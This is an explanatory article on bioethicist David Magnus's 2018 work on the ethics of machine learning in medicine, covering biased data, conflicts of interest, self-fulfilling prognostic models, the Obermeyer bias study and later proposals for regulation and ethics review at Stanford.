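In 2026, Stanford Medicine's *The American Journal of Bioethics (AJOB) Staff* page listed Magnus as editor-in-chief and Chloe Stowell as acting editor-in-chief. A later Stanford Medicine staff list lists Stowell as acting editor-in-chief of both AJOB and its sister journal for empirical research, and Magnus only as a professor. The omission of his editorship means little, because the same list also leaves out Holly Tabor's editorship of the sister journal.

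"Acting" usually means that someone is filling in while another person keeps the title or the post is vacant. Stanford has not said publicly why Stowell took on the role or for how long. The American Journal of Bioethics' *Our mission & team* page still lists Magnus as editor-in-chief.

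## How did Magnus come to write about machine learning in medicine, and have the arguments held up?

In March 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, a three-page opinion article that Magnus wrote with two Stanford colleagues, the anesthesiologist Danton Char and the informatician Nigam Shah. The article (Char, Shah and Magnus, 2018) described the ethical problems they expected as hospitals adopted machine learning, and other scholars have cited it widely.

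Machine learning is software that derives rules for prediction from past data. A program might process thousands of old patient records, each with its outcome, and work out which combinations of age, diagnoses and drugs tended to precede death. Without machine learning, a programmer would have to write the rule, such as one that flags every patient over 80 with two hospital stays in a year. When machine-learning software gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about a patient, it is a form of clinical decision support.

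Developers hold back some of the records for a final test. *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* (Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues, 2020), which Magnus co-wrote, compared this to an exam, where a student who has already seen the questions gets too high a score. A good result on the held-back records means that the software can predict what happened to past patients under the care they received, and much of the later argument depends on that condition.

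### How the three authors came together

Char works in pediatric cardiac anesthesia and had federal funding to study the ethics of expanded genetic testing in critically ill children. He worked on genome sequencing in such children with Magnus, Sandra Lee and Mildred Cho. When clinicians decide who gets a scarce organ, they may take a genetic finding into account even when it only suggests that a child will do badly. The 2018 article uses this example, which probably came from Char's research.

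Shah's background was in data. In 2014 he, Christopher Longhurst and Robert Harrington proposed adding a "green button" to the electronic medical record. A doctor whose patient was unlike anyone in the published trials could press it to see how similar patients had fared.

By the time of the article, Shah was also helping to lead a Stanford pilot that used machine learning to find patients who might need palliative care, which relieves symptoms and helps seriously ill people decide how they want to be treated. *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2017) gave two reasons for the pilot: doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live and so refer too few of them, and palliative care teams are too small to read every chart.

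The need for palliative care is hard to define, so the team predicted death within three to twelve months as a stand-in. They used the records of 221,284 patients and tested the model on about a tenth of them. With the threshold set so that 90 percent of flagged patients did die in that period, the model found 34 percent of all those who died, and 32 percent among patients who were in the hospital on the prediction date. These figures measure how well the model predicts death, not whether anyone received better care.

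In Hannon (2018), *Researchers say use of artificial intelligence in medicine raises ethical questions*, Magnus praised the pilot as an example of physicians and designers working closely together. The pilot was his co-author's project, so the praise is not independent. There is no published account of which of the three proposed the article. Char is listed first and Magnus last, the position medical journals usually give the senior author.

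### What the 2018 article argued

The authors first discussed biased data. Researchers had used findings from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, to predict heart disease in nonwhite populations. The predictions were too high for some groups and too low for others. In Vesely's *Ethical questions journalists should consider when reporting on AI in health care*, Char attributed these errors to the lack of nonwhite participants in the original study. Genetic predictions could fail in the same way for populations that geneticists have rarely studied. The authors also thought well-designed software could compensate for known biases or show where more research was needed.

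They were also concerned about designers' intentions. Uber had built a tool called Greyball to identify riders who might be undercover officials, and Volkswagen had programmed cars to cut their emissions only during tests. Char and colleagues thought makers of medical software could face similar temptations. Public ratings and payments depend on quality scores, so a program might steer doctors toward actions that raise the score without improving care. It might also recommend drugs or tests in which its maker had a financial stake, without the doctors using it knowing about that stake.

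The argument about authority is less familiar. Hospital doctors increasingly work in shifts, so fewer of them follow an illness from first symptoms to outcome. The profession's knowledge is coming to rest more on published studies and pooled records than on individual experience. Software built on those records may gain authority that nobody intended, especially where experts still disagree about the right diagnosis or treatment.

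The last argument concerned confidentiality and the fiduciary relationship, in which a physician must act in the patient's interest. Suppose a patient mentions past drug use and asks the doctor to keep it private. Because many people can read an electronic record, the doctor has to leave the drug use out. Decision support then can't take it into account, so the patient gets worse advice. Magnus and his coauthors added that patients increasingly deal with a health system instead of one physician, so it is unclear who owes them loyalty. They even wrote that a learning health system "will have agency".

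That claim needed more explanation than it got. Shah told The Stanford Daily that an algorithm is like a laboratory test, in that the doctor interprets the result in context and the doctor and patient keep the authority to decide. A laboratory test has no agency and owes nobody loyalty. If Shah's comparison is right, the duties stay with the people and institutions that use the software, and no new kind of moral actor is needed.

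Magnus was blunter in his own remarks to the newspaper than in the joint text. "The thing I'm most worried about is intentional bias built into the algorithm", he said, meaning bias that serves the developer's interest. He gave the example of software that assigns intensive care beds according to patients' insurance, and said that even a nonprofit hospital faced pressure over costs. He discussed who designs and pays for algorithms again in a September 2018 episode of *The Future of Everything*, a podcast hosted by Russ Altman, with whom he taught Stanford's bioengineering ethics course. He also predicted that physicians would eventually have to learn some computer science.

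The article has five references and no data of its own, and most of its claims are about what might happen. It recommends that physicians learn how developers build these systems, that nobody build them as black boxes, and that some mixture of policy, programming and task forces hold them to medicine's ethical standards. These remedies are thin, and the article does not specify which agency should act or what a hospital should check before switching a system on.

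The citations also don't show that readers absorbed the argument. Char and colleagues had written that algorithms *can* be designed to behave unethically. The 2020 review *Artificial intelligence with multi-functional machine learning platform development for better healthcare* turned this into a claim that most applied algorithms are designed to work in unethical conditions.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

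A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people act on it. The article mentions this danger only briefly, using the example of clinicians who always withdraw care after extreme prematurity or a brain injury.

A hypothetical example shows why the problem is hard to detect. Of 100 patients with a certain brain injury, 30 would survive if treated, but doctors expect the worst and withdraw care from all 100, who then die. Software trained on these records will put the risk of death at 100 percent. When the next 100 patients arrive, the doctors see that figure and withdraw care again, and all of them die. The software's predictions were correct, but 30 people in the second group could have lived. The hospital can't discover the mistake from its own records because they contain no treated patients. Somebody would have to treat some of these patients or find a hospital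 that does.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, of which a journal version followed in 2025, proved that similar harm can arise even when every past patient received treatment. In their hypothetical example, a cancer center wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model relies on how fast the tumor grows, and patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation, so the center stops treating exactly the patients who benefit.

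The authors measured accuracy with a statistic called the AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the center used to treat everyone, and that 60 of 100 patients with slow tumors and 40 of 100 with fast ones lived six months. After the change, survival in the fast group falls to 20, while the slow group, which radiation never helped, stays at 60. Twenty more people die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups is larger.

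| Invented example | Everyone treated | Only slow tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumors: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast tumors: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The two cases differ because the brain injury software does no harm as van Amsterdam and colleagues define it. They call a model harmful only if some group does worse than it did before, and doctors were already withdrawing care. The software makes this old mistake look like a scientific result, so it is harder to correct. A second theorem covers this case. If a model's predicted risks match patients' outcomes both before and after a hospital adopts it, the model has changed nothing and is useless for decisions.

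Conversely, a useful model can seem to get worse after its launch, because doctors save some of the patients it predicted would die. A hospital that judges models by their accuracy could therefore keep a harmful one and withdraw a good one.

This strengthens the 2018 warning but weakens the remedy. A physician could know exactly which data went into the cancer model and how it worked and still miss the harm, because the harm depends on how much each group gains from treatment, which the model does not estimate. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no trait and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. They show that such harm can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does.

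The Stanford palliative care model seems safer in this respect, because its prediction leads to an offer of extra help. But the danger returns if somebody uses the same prediction for another purpose. Char pointed out to Vesely that patients in their last month of life are very expensive to treat, so a hospital could use predictions of death to save money as easily as to improve care.

### Bias and profit in real systems

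The clearest confirmation of the warning about bias came a year later, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019). They examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra support. The software used each patient's predicted costs as a measure of medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software ranked the Black patients as less needy.

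At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The error lay in the choice of what to predict. The palliative care team had made the same kind of choice when it used death to stand for need. Black patients were in the data, so the mechanism differed from the one in the Framingham example, and the software did not use race. There was no sign that the designers meant to disadvantage anyone, which counts against Magnus's view that intentional bias was the greatest danger. But he had also asked Hannon what would happen if somebody designed an algorithm around saving money, and this one was designed around predicting spending and produced unfair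 results.

Intentional bias has happened too. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records software, would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company had taken payments from an opioid maker in return for alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. Char and colleagues had described almost exactly this scheme, but the alerts were already running when their article appeared, and they were ordinary programmed decision support that did not need machine learning.

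Hospitals' oversight of predictive models has lagged behind their use. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analyzed a 2023 national survey and found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and only 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to check. The survey did not measure harm, but it suggests that many hospitals would not notice a problem like the one Obermeyer found, and that even an accuracy check would miss the cancer center's mistake.

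In January 2025 Magnus went further than the article had. He told The Stanford Daily that "even if you can get rid of bias", social determinants of health, the conditions outside the clinic that affect health, such as income and housing, would remain and could reinforce discrimination. For example, a model might correctly predict that patients without stable housing recover badly from a transplant. If a hospital gave organs to the patients with the best predicted outcomes, it would turn homeless patients away, and an audit of the model would find no error. Fixing this would require changing how the hospital uses the prediction or improving patients' housing.

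There is less evidence on authority. The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, argued that medical AI changes a doctor's judgment even when the doctor is kept "in the loop". A doctor who follows a recommendation that turns out badly can share the blame with the hospital and the vendor, while a doctor who rejects one may look reckless if the result is bad. This argument is a good reason to doubt Shah's comparison with a laboratory test, at least for software that recommends an action, but like the 2018 article it offers no data.

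### From warnings to remedies

Char supplied some of the missing detail. In 2020 he, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and the pediatrician Chris Feudtner published an evaluation framework in AJOB, the journal Magnus edits. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a literature review, the framework sets out questions and oversight tasks for each stage of a system's life, from the first idea to use in the clinic. The three answered their commentators in *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, where they called the framework valuable and even necessary "but never comprehensive". Abràmoff founded a company that sells diagnostic AI, so he brought a developer's knowledge and interests to the work.

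Char later tested a way of finding ethical problems in systems that a hospital already uses. His slides for *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI* include a case study of predicting death to guide advance care planning, the kind of prediction central to Shah's pilot.

As part of his work on research and regulation, Magnus helped design Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) described the review in *ESR* after its first year. Applicants for grants from the university's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI) must state the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A faculty panel responds, and the institute releases no money until the process is complete. Unlike benchside consultation, which had reached only the scientists who asked for it, the review covered every project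 the institute wanted to fund.

The panel handled 41 proposals that year. It sent questions or suggestions back to all the large projects and 29 percent of the small ones. Of the researchers surveyed, 58 percent felt the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. These are self-reports, and the researchers had reason to speak well of a process that controlled their funding.

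In 2023 Magnus, Cho, Altman and two Stanford fellows called for stronger regulation of AI in biomedicine. Their paper named the institutions that the 2018 article had left out. According to Stanford HAI's *Urgent Call for AI to “Do No Harm” in Biomedicine* (2023), they wanted the Food and Drug Administration to require developers to disclose where their training data came from and whether it represents the patients concerned. Medicare and Medicaid could attach conditions to payment, and the body that accredits hospitals could set standards. The fellows' posts were named after the AI division of the drug maker GSK.

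In *How to regulate AI?* (Slack, 2023), Magnus said he did not expect Congress to pass a comprehensive law, so regulation would have to come from many places. He saw an advantage in this because a funder can change its rules quickly. He also said he was as worried about too much regulation as about too little.

His later work deals more with misuse. Applicants to the ethics review kept asking how to stop others from abusing their research, and Magnus said they "had no idea of what to do". Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues offered an answer in *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (2024). Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), which calls Magnus a co-lead author, lists restricted access, audits of training data and procedures for halting a project among the measures. One danger is that drug discovery software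 can also design poisons. In 2022 researchers reported that theirs had produced more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

Another is the surveillance of patients through sensors. Magnus and his co-authors examined this in the 2020 paper on ambient intelligence. They noted that thermal images can hide the identity of the people filmed, unlike full video, but may miss features that a research project needs to study. The choice is now practical. In November 2026, Stanford HAI reported on a system that films intensive care patients around the clock for early signs of delirium.

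Magnus's most recent substantial statement on the subject is a February 2025 AJOB editorial, *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors opposed giving overworked review boards the job of preventing harm to groups, including harm from biased AI in health systems. They wanted researchers to take that responsibility themselves, helped by processes like Stanford's, and wanted ethical conduct to count toward tenure and promotion. This approach suits university scientists better than the companies that worried Magnus in 2018. A developer who profits from a biased recommendation is unlikely to stop because a colleague encourages reflection, so the 2023 proposals on payment and accreditation look stronger there.

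Stanford Medicine lists Magnus on the leadership pages of RAISE Health, a joint initiative with Stanford HAI on responsible AI in medicine, but his profile there names no specific role. He has made few public comments on AI outside medicine. He has discussed bioweapons, and the Ethics and Society Review covers AI research in any field. He does not appear to have commented publicly on whether advanced AI could escape human control.
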